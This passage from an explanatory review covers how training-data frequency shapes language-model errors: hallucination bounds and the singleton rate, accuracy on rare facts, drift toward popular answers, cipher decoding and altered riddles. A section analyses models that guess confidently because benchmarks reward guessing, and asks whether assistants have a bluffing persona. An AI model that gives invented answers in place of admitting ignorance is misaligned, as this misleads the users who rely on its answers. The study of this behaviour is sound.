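If large base models share this bias, they should replace long-range dependencies with local ones. In "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should agree with "keys", but the nearest noun is "cabinet", so a model that relies on the last few words will give "is" too much probability. This is the best supported of the predictions. Models of up to 12 billion parameters shift from single-word statistics to longer phrases, and Michaelov and colleagues cite studies in which larger models still predicted common phrases where the context made them wrong. But Michaelov and colleagues counted only phrases of up to five words, and Belrose and colleagues left out pairs of words separated by a gap. Neither study directly tested whether models learn a dependency across 50 words later than one across two.

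Chan and colleagues found the same phases, in the same order, in small models and in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The OLMo 2 models were trained on natural text without added comparisons, and not every phase appeared for every task and model size. A general preference for simple patterns may grow with model size. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that GPT-3 favored number sequences that a short formula could generate, and that larger versions did so more strongly. Untrained models showed the preference too, so it can't come entirely from the training text.

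We should also expect models to treat exceptions as if they followed the rule. The evidence comes mostly from small models, such as those of Kulikov and colleagues, which lost some of the most probable sequences in languages that mixed regular patterns with arbitrary exceptions. Errors in the training data can have the same effect. Suppose the answer to a question is yes only when three particular bits are all 1, and a quarter of all bits are recorded wrongly. When all three are recorded as 1, the true bits are all 1 only 42% of the time (0.75³). The best guess from the recorded bits is then always "no", so even a perfect learner would miss the exception.

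In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on corrupted inputs. On many random functions, the models did almost as well as possible on other corrupted inputs but failed on clean ones. The researchers attribute this partly to the transformers' own bias toward simplicity and partly to the data, since the best function for corrupted data is usually simpler than the true one. Either cause could explain why a language model fails to learn an exception to a rule.

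The prediction that models will neglect rare interactions between words is the most speculative. Negation behaves somewhat like parity, because each negation reverses the meaning. For example, "It is false that he did not refuse" means that he refused. Large models have seen many short examples, so they would probably make mistakes mainly in longer or more unusual combinations, and mainly when they have to answer immediately. This is an extrapolation from small transformers and strings of bits, and Altabaa and colleagues found that pretrained language models behave differently from small transformers trained from scratch.

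## Birthdays and other rarely mentioned facts

A person's birthday follows no rule, so a model can learn it only from text that states it. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Researchers call such plausible but false statements hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues use this example to introduce a theory of how often a base model can be expected to make such errors. The theory relies mainly on how often each fact appears in the training data, and it applies even if that data contains no mistakes.

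### Estimating what the training data left out

Suppose we draw 10,000 statements of people's birthdays at random from everything people write, and 2,000 of them concern someone whose birthday appears only once in the sample. The Good-Turing estimate, an idea of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953, is that about 20% of further statements would concern people whose birthdays are not in the sample.

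The estimate works because a statement removed at random from the sample can be treated as a new draw. Its fact is missing from the other 9,999 statements only if that fact appeared exactly once in the full sample, and the chance of that is 2,000 in 10,000. This reasoning holds for any distribution of facts, and with 10,000 statements the estimate is usually accurate to within a percentage point or two.

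Kalai and colleagues call this fraction the singleton rate. Its denominator is the number of statements, not people, so a celebrity's birthday that appears 50 times counts 50 times.

### Why good prediction leads to false statements

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) use the estimate to set a lower limit on hallucination. They assume ideal conditions, in which every document contains at most one fact, all the facts are true, and the model generates text without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, so nothing in the training data shows which unseen statements are true.

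The argument depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Here, a language model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have that probability, on average, in real text. If 20% of real statements report facts missing from the training data, a calibrated model will also produce unseen statements about 20% of the time. False statements about lunch far outnumber true ones, and the model can't distinguish them, so nearly all of that 20% will be false. This resembles mass covering, because a model can't assign probability to unseen truths without also assigning it to falsehoods.

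In its simplest form, the result is that with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. The last term allows for sampling error, and the one before it is tiny when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. To measure miscalibration, Kalai and Vempala group statements to which the model gives similar probabilities, replace each statement's true probability with its group's average, and take the total variation distance between the result and the model's own distribution.

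A model that only repeats sentences from its training data never hallucinates. But it assigns zero probability to the unseen facts that make up 20% of real statements, so its miscalibration is at least 0.2, and the lower limit on its hallucination rate falls to zero.

Kalai and Vempala also prove that this lower limit on hallucination cannot be much higher in general. Their proof uses a simple algorithm that memorizes the training facts. It outputs a random unseen statement with probability equal to the singleton rate, and otherwise repeats a memorized fact. The algorithm would be useless as a language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate.

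### From generating statements to classifying them

Kalai and colleagues later derived a more general limit by comparing generation with an easier task, which is to decide whether a given statement is valid. Half of the test items are valid statements drawn from the data distribution p, and half are errors drawn evenly from the set E of all plausible errors. Any language model q can serve as a classifier for this task if we accept a statement x whenever q(x) > 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. With V for the set of valid statements and A for the accepted ones, they prove that

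generation error ≥ 2 × (classification error) − |V|/|E| − δ, where δ = |q(A) − p(A)|.

The proof is short. Twice the classification error equals the share of errors the classifier accepts plus the share of valid text it rejects.

- Each accepted error has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the accepted share of errors is at most the total probability that the model gives them.
- The rejected share of valid text is at most δ more than the total probability that the model gives to everything rejected. That total consists of the rejected errors' probability and at most 1/|E| for each rejected valid statement, or |V|/|E| altogether.

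Adding the two parts gives the model's whole probability of generating an error, plus |V|/|E| and δ.

δ is a weak measure of miscalibration because it compares only the total probability above one threshold. Kalai and colleagues expect it to be small in base models. If the total were too high or too low, multiplying the probabilities of all accepted statements by one constant and renormalizing would reduce the cross-entropy, and training should make this simple adjustment.

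For questions about birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". With N training examples, the limit for arbitrary facts becomes

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, a model with δ = 0 must be wrong at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues prove that some calibrated algorithm has an error rate no higher than just over 20%, so the two limits are close. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 0.9, which makes the lower limit negative and therefore useless.

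The theory predicts that models will make errors about birthdays that appear only in an obituary, but not about Einstein's birthday or about arithmetic, which follows rules that a model can learn. Kalai and Vempala point out that references to books and articles usually appear in several places, such as the author's web page and indexes, so rarity does not explain why chatbots invent so many of them. They suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause.

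The theory doesn't predict which wrong answer a model will give. In its simplest version, the amount of error would be predictable, but all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so wrong birthdays would be spread evenly over the calendar.

### Accuracy and frequency

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The base model BLOOM-176B correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 such documents and over 55% of questions with about 10,000.

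One experiment tested whether the number of relevant training documents itself affects accuracy, since questions about obscure subjects might also be harder. A model with 4.8 billion parameters was trained twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents and hardly changed on those that had had few, which the original model already answered badly. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, but this made it only slightly worse overall.

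These results are worse than the theory requires. The singleton rate doesn't explain errors on facts that appear ten times, yet BLOOM failed on most questions with about ten relevant documents. This is partly because many documents counted as relevant don't answer the question. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, only a third contained enough information to do so. The remaining errors presumably come from limited capacity and training, so the singleton rate should be read as a lower bound on the error rate rather than a prediction of it.

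Kandpal and colleagues also found that the same facts tend to be rare across five large text collections, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. This could help explain why models from different companies get the same questions wrong.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports the same pattern in several languages, including Russian, where the model almost perfectly recalled facts that occurred more than 1,000 times. Larger models do better, but the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that the gains come mainly from questions about popular subjects.

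In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory directly by controlling how often facts recurred. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on lists giving an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. A slope of one half is consistent with the limit because miscalibration also rose.

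Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned T5 and GPT-2 models on invented biographies. Fewer singletons again meant fewer hallucinations. The limit also suggests that deliberate miscalibration could reduce hallucination, so they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each near the end of training. In the smallest T5 model, this cut hallucinations by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. The model had become more likely to produce the facts it knew well, without learning more facts. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8 to 10%. Miscalibration therefore makes a lower hallucination rate possible but doesn't guarantee it.

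Frequency also affects tasks that follow rules. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) gave the 6-billion-parameter base model GPT-J multiplication problems after two worked examples. It got 36% right overall, but its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of numbers than for the least frequent tenth. Some of this gap may arise because small and round numbers are both common and easy to multiply, but that is less likely to explain why accuracy differed by more than 20 points between 24 and 23. Even the rarer numbers appeared millions of times, so missing information can't be the cause. The model had learned multiplication badly, but best for the numbers that were most common in its training data. The gap almost disappeared for very simple tasks, such as converting decades to years.

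Rarity doesn't explain every invented fact. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) describes a class of hallucinations that occur mainly on popular subjects and resemble correct answers in the model's internal activity. A subject's popularity therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether an answer is true.

### Do wrong answers drift toward common ones?

A model that hasn't learned an individual fact may still have learned which answers are common. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small transformers on invented biographies that gave each person's date and place of birth, university, degree subject, employer and home city. The models first learned how common each date, place or employer was overall. They then stopped improving for a time almost proportional to the number of people, and only afterward learned facts about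 individuals. The order was the same across model sizes and in a recurrent network. During the period without improvement, a model giving its most likely answer would name a common birthplace for everyone.

*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) looked for this drift in post-trained assistants. It measured an answer's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. When open models gave the wrong birthplace for a basketball player, the wrong city was more popular than the right one 69 to 79% of the time. GPT-3.5 gave 8,667 wrong birthplaces, but only about 13% of them were distinct.

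If a model guessed by drawing cities at random in proportion to how many players were born in each, its guess and the truth would be two draws from the same distribution, so a wrong guess would name a more popular city than the correct one about half the time. The observed figures are clearly higher. But the researchers always took the most probable token, as in the 1 January example, which would favor popular cities even if the model's probabilities were perfectly calibrated. Sampling answers instead would show whether the probabilities themselves are too high for popular cities.

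The drift was much weaker for film directors and singers. The open models' wrong answers were more popular than the right ones 44 to 64% of the time. The wrong directors GPT-3.5 named were usually more obscure than the right ones, with a median of 5 language editions against 21. A film's title may hint at its language, period or genre, which would give a model more information to use than general popularity.

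In some errors, the model gives a name associated with the subject rather than a more popular name. Ni and colleagues give the example of naming a film's producer as its director. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) suggests that this happens because models tend to learn which words appear together rather than the relation between them.

The newest evidence comes from *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026), which varied the popularity of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions while keeping each question and its correct answer the same. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was right 67.3% of the time when the wrong options were less popular than the correct answer and 58.7% when they were more popular. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 64.6% and 55.4%. Several smaller models showed no such drop. Llama-3-8B,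 for example, scored 44.9% and 45.5%. The researchers suggest that very famous wrong answers can be easier to rule out.

These differences in accuracy are better evidence than the study's main statistic, a correlation of about −0.9 between being correct and choosing a popular option. When every wrong option is more popular than the right one, any mistake means choosing a more popular option, so even random guessing would produce a strong negative correlation.

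The drift toward common places therefore occurs for some kinds of fact but not all. None of these studies measured it for dates, so the preference for 1 January remains a prediction.

### Ignorance and miscalibration

Not knowing a rare fact is different from misjudging the probability of a rare event. A model that has never read someone's birthday can give each date a probability of 1/365, which is a good estimate for a person it knows nothing about. This probability is far too low for the true date and too high for the other 364, but the probabilities correctly add up to 1.

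LeBrun and colleagues found that models underestimate the probability of rare sentences and overestimate that of garbled ones. The theory is also compatible with this finding, because the total probability that models assign to improbable strings can still be correct.

Zucchet and colleagues provide the clearest evidence about rare or unseen cases. In the middle period of training, their models' predictions were well calibrated, and their loss matched the best achievable using only how common each answer is, with no information about individuals. As soon as the models began to learn about individuals, they became overconfident about people who were not in the training data, which made their probabilities for those people worse. So far we can predict that this overconfidence will appear, but not which wrong answers it will favor, so it would be useful to know whether models trained with different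 seeds become confident of the same ones.

Miao and Kearns found that as the singleton rate fell in their bigram models, miscalibration among the lowest-probability statements shrank toward zero. Rare facts therefore affected calibration as well as accuracy.

Evidence from large models is less direct. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. But good calibration on questions with four options is only weak evidence of good calibration on events with a probability of one in a thousand.

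The assistants that Ni and colleagues tested seem badly overconfident, though their real overconfidence may be smaller than it looks. Qwen2.5-7B got only 4% of the players' birthplaces right, with an average confidence of 79%. The researchers defined confidence as the average probability of an answer's tokens, which can be much higher than the probability of the whole answer. If a model gives "Los" a probability of 30% and then "Angeles" 99%, the average is about 65%, but the probability of "Los Angeles" is only about 30%.

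Abdallah and colleagues report that confidence stayed between 54 and 59% while accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular choices to 3% for the most popular. These figures exaggerate the problem, because popular options were wrong far more often in their tests than they would be in ordinary questions.

A more direct test would use events whose true frequencies are known. For example, researchers could have a base model complete the birth dates of many invented people and compare the probability it assigns to 29 February with that date's frequency in the training text.

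### Do models guess because tests reward guessing?

A student who leaves an exam question blank gets no marks, so even a wild guess is worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues argue that the same incentive keeps assistants from admitting ignorance. If only a correct answer earns a point, guessing a birthday at random has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit but could still score an admission of ignorance below a flawed answer.

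This explanation applies to post-training and to developers' choices about which models to release. It can't explain why base models invent facts, because their training doesn't reward them for passing tests. A base model completes "Adam Kalai was born on" with a date because such sentences usually continue that way and, as Kalai and Vempala note, writers rarely break off a sentence to say they don't know.

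Pretraining explains why the wrong answers occur and why they are concentrated among rare facts. BLOOM and GPT-J show the effect of frequency even though they were not trained as assistants, and Miao and Kearns changed the hallucination rate by changing only how often facts appeared in the training data. Post-training affects whether the model gives one of those wrong answers or says that it doesn't know. An assistant could avoid most hallucinations by declining to answer, but its output would then no longer match the distribution of ordinary text.

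A model with a bluffing persona would also give wrong answers mainly about rare facts, because it would have no need to invent well-known ones such as Einstein's birthday. This pattern is therefore not evidence against a persona in an assistant, but it can be explained without a persona or a reward for guessing.

The evidence that grading causes the guessing is weaker than the evidence about frequency. Kalai and colleagues show that grading creates an incentive to guess, but not that this incentive changed any particular model. Abdallah and colleagues found that models chose "None of the above" only 11% of the time when it was correct, less often than if they had picked at random. This is consistent with a habit of guessing, but the models varied widely. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-7B chose it 3% of the time and DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose it 69% of the time.

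Kalai and colleagues propose that test writers specify how confident a model should be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores zero. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses nine points, so a model that is exactly 90% sure can expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points from answering. It should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. Developers could also use this scoring rule to test whether grading causes the guessing, by post-training two copies of one base model on the same questions and penalizing mistakes in only one. If it does, the penalized copy should say "I don't know" more often, especially about rare facts, but its remaining wrong answers should still tend to be common places.

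## Ciphers and altered riddles: answers pulled toward common text

Decoding a simple cipher needs no guessing, unlike giving a birthday the model has never read, because the rule gives exactly one right answer. In a shift cipher, the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet, and the reader moves it back. With a shift of 13, or rot-13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". The rule works for any message, so a model should decode unusual messages as accurately as ordinary ones.

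In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a network trained to predict internet text would be influenced by the statistics of that text in every other task. They therefore predicted that a model would do better when the right answer is likely text (output probability) and when its training text contains many examples of the task (task probability). They expected it to do somewhat better when the question is likely text (input probability).

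The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which follow a fixed rule, such as decoding ciphers, reversing lists of words, sorting, counting and arithmetic. The likely answers were 100 sentences from a news site. They made less likely answers by replacing some words with improbable words of the same length, and very unlikely ones by also shuffling the words. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on the likely and very unlikely answers.

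| Task | Likely answers | Very unlikely answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translating Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

In the last task, the question and answer are nearly the same text, so either could cause the gap. For rot-13, the researchers checked that the coded messages were about equally improbable in all three groups.

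GPT-4 also did better on common versions of a task than on rare ones. Pig Latin moves the opening consonants of each word to the end and adds "ay". Its variants differ only in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel. GPT-4 translated 42% of sentences correctly into the most common variant and 23% into a rare one. With shift ciphers, it decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Difficulty can't explain why it did well on 1 and 3 but not on 2. Shifts of 1 and 3 are common in explanations of ciphers (Julius Caesar used 3), while a shift of 2 is rare.

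Sorting provides a control. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 scored 80% on the first and 32% on the second. Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers with 82% accuracy in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

The effect of input probability was smaller, as predicted. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of likely sentences into rot-13 and 11% of very unlikely ones, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

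Both models had also undergone post-training, so the experiments don't show that learning to predict text is enough to cause these effects. McCoy and colleagues expect prediction to matter most because it takes up most of the training.

### Why the familiar sentence wins

Bayes' rule explains the effect of output probability. If x is the coded message and y is a possible decoding, then

P(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) × P(y).

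The first factor on the right measures how well the decoding fits the code, and the second measures how likely the decoding is as text, regardless of the code. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second can't change the result. But trained networks rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero, so some wrong answers remain possible, and those that are more likely as text have an advantage.

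One of the test sentences asked whether some people were building a bridge "of their owl". Suppose the code favors "owl" over "own" by 20 to 1, as far as the model can tell, but ordinary text favors "own" by 1,000 to 1. Then

P(own | x) / P(owl | x) = (1/20) × 1,000 = 50.

The familiar word wins by 50 to 1, even though the model's reading of the code points to the right one.

The same arithmetic shows when the familiar answer should lose. "Owl" and "own" differ by one letter. If each differing letter provided independent evidence of 20 to 1 for the right answer, two letters would provide 400 to 1, and the familiar answer, with prior odds of 1,000 to 1, would still win by 2.5 to 1. Three letters would provide 8,000 to 1, and the right answer would win by 8 to 1. When a model reads a cipher fairly well, most of its errors should therefore differ from the right answer by only one or two letters.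 When it reads the cipher badly, each letter provides little evidence either way, and its answers should be common text that has little to do with the message.

McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a network performs this calculation. Bayes' rule describes the best guess for someone unsure of the code, and on ordinary messages a 50-to-1 preference for "own" would usually be right. The model makes errors because it decodes the message imperfectly, and the statistics of ordinary text determine the direction of those errors. They are structured errors, like naming a popular city when unsure of a birthplace.

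### Fluent wrong answers

The Bayesian account predicts which wrong answers a model will give, which the theory of rare facts does not. To test this, McCoy and colleagues replaced one word in each of their likely sentences with an improbable word that differed by at most two letters. When they encoded these sentences in rot-13, both models produced the familiar word more often than the correct one. GPT-4 changed "owl" to "own" and "otters" to "others".

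GPT-4 could hardly decode rot-10, a rare cipher. Its answers were on average 68 single-letter edits away from the correct sentence, compared with about 3 for rot-13. Some of the rot-10 answers were famous quotations, including the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy, a version of the quick brown fox sentence, and a motivational saying often credited to Aristotle.

Other errors fit this account less neatly. A sentence beginning "This decision was influenced by the political climate" came out as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language". "Decryption" is much rarer than "decision", so its overall frequency can't explain the mistake. But the instructions had mentioned ciphers and decoding, which made related words more likely. The account can cover such cases if P(y) means the probability of the answer given the instructions, but then predicting errors requires considering the whole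 prompt.

### Chance, memory and probability in step-by-step decoding

Models decode ciphers much better when they write out their work. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, used this to separate three influences on the result. They gave GPT-4 seven-letter strings, ranging from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", encoded with each of the 25 shift ciphers. The model had to decode one letter per line and then give the whole word. Its average accuracy was 32%, compared with zero for most shifts when it answered immediately. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic.

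Each influence should leave a different mark on the results:

- If every small step has some chance of going wrong, accuracy should fall as the number of steps grows. A shift of 25 can be undone by moving forward one place, so a shift of k takes min(k, 26 − k) steps, and 13 takes the most.
- If the model has memorized common ciphers, accuracy should jump at 13, the most common shift on the web.
- If output probability matters, common words should be easier than nonsense.

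All three effects appeared. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and rose again toward 25, but it also jumped at 13. At that shift, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most common words and 26% of the nonsense strings. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends. The number of steps may also explain why GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13 in the earlier study, even though 13 is more common.

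With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded every letter correctly for 16 of 100 common words and 16 of 100 nonsense strings, but its final answer was right for 70% of the common words and 26% of the nonsense strings. Output probability therefore had its effect entirely when the model put the letters together. For common words, the model gave the right answer after 55 faulty sets of letters and a wrong answer after only one correct set. For nonsense strings, it gave the right answer after 19 faulty sets and a wrong answer after 9 of the 16 correct sets. Prabhakar and colleagues give the example of a model that decodes the letters S, T, A, Z and then writes "STAY".

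These 9 cases suggest that GPT-4 gave ordinary spelling too much weight, since it had already written the correct letters. But the letters it wrote usually contained at least one error, so giving ordinary spelling some weight was justified.

Even the errors in the individual steps weren't entirely random. With a shift of 20, many of the wrong letters were the ones a shift of 6 would have given. Moving back 20 places gives the same letter as moving forward 6, but GPT-4 apparently mixed up the direction and moved back 6.

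### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was an early model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. The model also generated more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

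The gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared with o1-preview. GPT-4 scored 76% at forming a word from the first letters of a list of words, but 3% when it had to use the second letters. o1-preview scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. But McCoy and colleagues found that the gap returned when they made the tasks harder. o1-preview was better at sorting words into alphabetical order than reverse alphabetical order when all the words began with "i", and better at shift ciphers with a shift of 13 than a shift of 12 when the sentences were unlikely.

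We would expect this on the Bayesian account, because reasoning improves the model's reading of the code. If the evidence for "owl" rises from 20 to 1 to 100,000 to 1, the right word becomes 100 times as likely as the familiar one. The familiar word can become the more likely answer again if the task is harder or the correct sentence is even less likely.

GPT-4 and o1-preview are old models, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models decode ciphers. In *PUZZLING-BENCH*, a collection of 23,777 human-written puzzles that includes ciphers and riddles, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-6.1 solved 74.8% of a set of 255. The nine models they tested tended to fail on the same puzzles, and the best two models together solved only one more puzzle than the best model alone. These shared failures could be due to some puzzles being harder than others, so measuring the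 pull toward common text would require puzzles that are equally hard but differ in how likely their answers are.

### Riddles with one detail changed

In a well-known riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In a study described by the New York hospital system Mount Sinai, researchers changed the riddle to state that the boy's father was the surgeon. Some models still answered that the surgeon was the mother. *ChatGPT-o1 and the Pitfalls of Familiar Reasoning in Medical Ethics* (Soffer, Sorin and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the study, reports that o1 didn't consistently avoid such mistakes.

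The Bayesian account applies here too. Nearly every word of the altered riddle matches a text that appears all over the web, always with the same answer, and only one detail points to a different answer. We need larger sets of riddles to tell how common the problem is.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made trivial versions of 97 famous puzzles. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn the third color, and the solver must decide whether all of them can end up the same color. They can't, and proving it takes some mathematics. The altered version has 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, which can all turn maroon by meeting in purple-yellow pairs.

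Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is the name of the horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The researchers tested nine models ten times on each item and report that none of the models used extended reasoning. The table shows some results from both studies.

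| Test | Model | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 puzzles made trivial | GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| | o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |
| 30 riddles without the trick | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

The nine models in the riddle study averaged 84.9% accuracy on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered versions. 100 human participants showed the opposite pattern, scoring 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. Many of the riddles end with "How is this possible?", which suggests a trick even when there isn't one, but people read the same words and usually gave the plain answer.

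All nine models did worse on the altered riddles over repeated trials, so the errors are not due to chance. They are not inevitable either, because Gemini 3.1 Pro made few of them. Extended reasoning might have helped the other models, since in the puzzle study the performance of o3, which reasons before answering, dropped much less than that of GPT-4o.

Reasoning models scored lower on a third set, *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), which has 149 variations on 25 classic puzzles. Models were nearly perfect on the originals, but on the variations o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. o3 solved 48 variations that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 missed. Some of the variations are strange enough to be hard, so a wrong answer to one of these is not necessarily recalled from the original puzzle. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot,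 rainy day without getting any fur wet, and the solver must say whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald.

### Does the model remember the riddle or suspect a trick?

A persona could also explain the mistakes on altered riddles. The model might be simulating a clever character who suspects a trick in every question, as Marks and colleagues suggested for Claude's odd reply about 3 + 5. Fascendini and colleagues found that 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles involved looking for a trick that wasn't there. This fits the persona explanation, but a model that just repeated the original riddle's answer would also appear to be looking for a trick.

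The two explanations predict errors on different riddles. If memorization is the cause, a model should do worst on altered versions of the riddles it has memorized best. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model did this, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall lowered the odds of a right answer on the altered version by about a quarter.

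This favors memory as the explanation, but the most famous riddles are also the easiest to recognize as riddles, so they might arouse the most suspicion. Memory also doesn't make the error inevitable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, more than any other model, but they had the lowest and highest scores on the altered versions.

Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of their trivial puzzles in a new setting while keeping the logic the same. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever fans of two different teams meet. All nine models did better on the rewritten puzzles, by between 5 and 19 percentage points, though a character who suspects tricks should be just as wary of the football fans. For o3 the gain was 5 points, or about three puzzles, so the consistency across models is more convincing than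 any single result. The models still got between 20% and 52% of the rewritten puzzles wrong, which memory of the original wording can't easily explain.

Malek and colleagues found that o1 got 22 of the 97 trivial puzzles wrong by reproducing the original solution almost exactly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so for 40. Suspicion alone wouldn't explain why these answers repeat the original solution when it no longer fits.

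A third explanation falls between these two. Almost every riddle on the web has a trick answer, so a model could learn that text in the form of a riddle calls for one, without remembering the particular riddle or simulating a suspicious character. Fascendini and colleagues accept that this inference could be statistically reasonable. On riddles, this explanation makes almost the same predictions as the persona explanation.

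Researchers could help separate these explanations by writing riddles that no model has seen, then removing the trick from each. If the errors come from remembering particular riddles, they should disappear. They should remain if the model has learned to expect tricks in riddles or is simulating a suspicious character. To distinguish between those two, researchers could ask plain questions on other subjects, such as train times or recipes, where only a model simulating a suspicious character should still look for tricks.

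It would also help to alter familiar texts that never had a trick. Mount Sinai describes one such case, based on a standard medical ethics problem in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. The researchers changed the story so that the parents had already agreed, but many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal. Suspicion of trick questions doesn't explain GPT-4's mistakes with ciphers, and it doesn't explain this answer either, because the original problem involves no trick. A pull toward common text could explain both, but Mount Sinai gives no error rates for the transfusion case, so a larger set of such texts would be a much stronger test.

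## Survey answers and the smoothing of small groups

Opinion questions have no right answer, but pollsters have recorded how thousands of people answer them, so researchers can compare a model's answers with those of a whole population or of one group within it. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compares models' answers with those of 60 groups of Americans, using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization.

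They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they took the model's next-token probabilities for the option letters (A, B and so on) and rescaled them to add up to 1. They then compared this distribution with a group's answers. For a question with N options, the score is

alignment = 1 − W/(N − 1),

where W is the average number of steps that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" and the model always picks the next of four options, W is 1 and the alignment is 0.67. If the model always picks the last option, the alignment is 0.

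The base models best matched people with low incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's post-trained models best matched people who were liberal, educated and well off. The differences between groups were small. For example, the post-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with very conservative people. This model matched every ideological group worse than the base model davinci did, partly because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, while people disagree.

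Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the base models resemble one another because they learned from similar pools of internet writers. They also point out that the post-trained models match groups similar to the contractors who rated answers for an earlier OpenAI model, but they don't conclude that the contractors caused the shift.

### Shuffling the options

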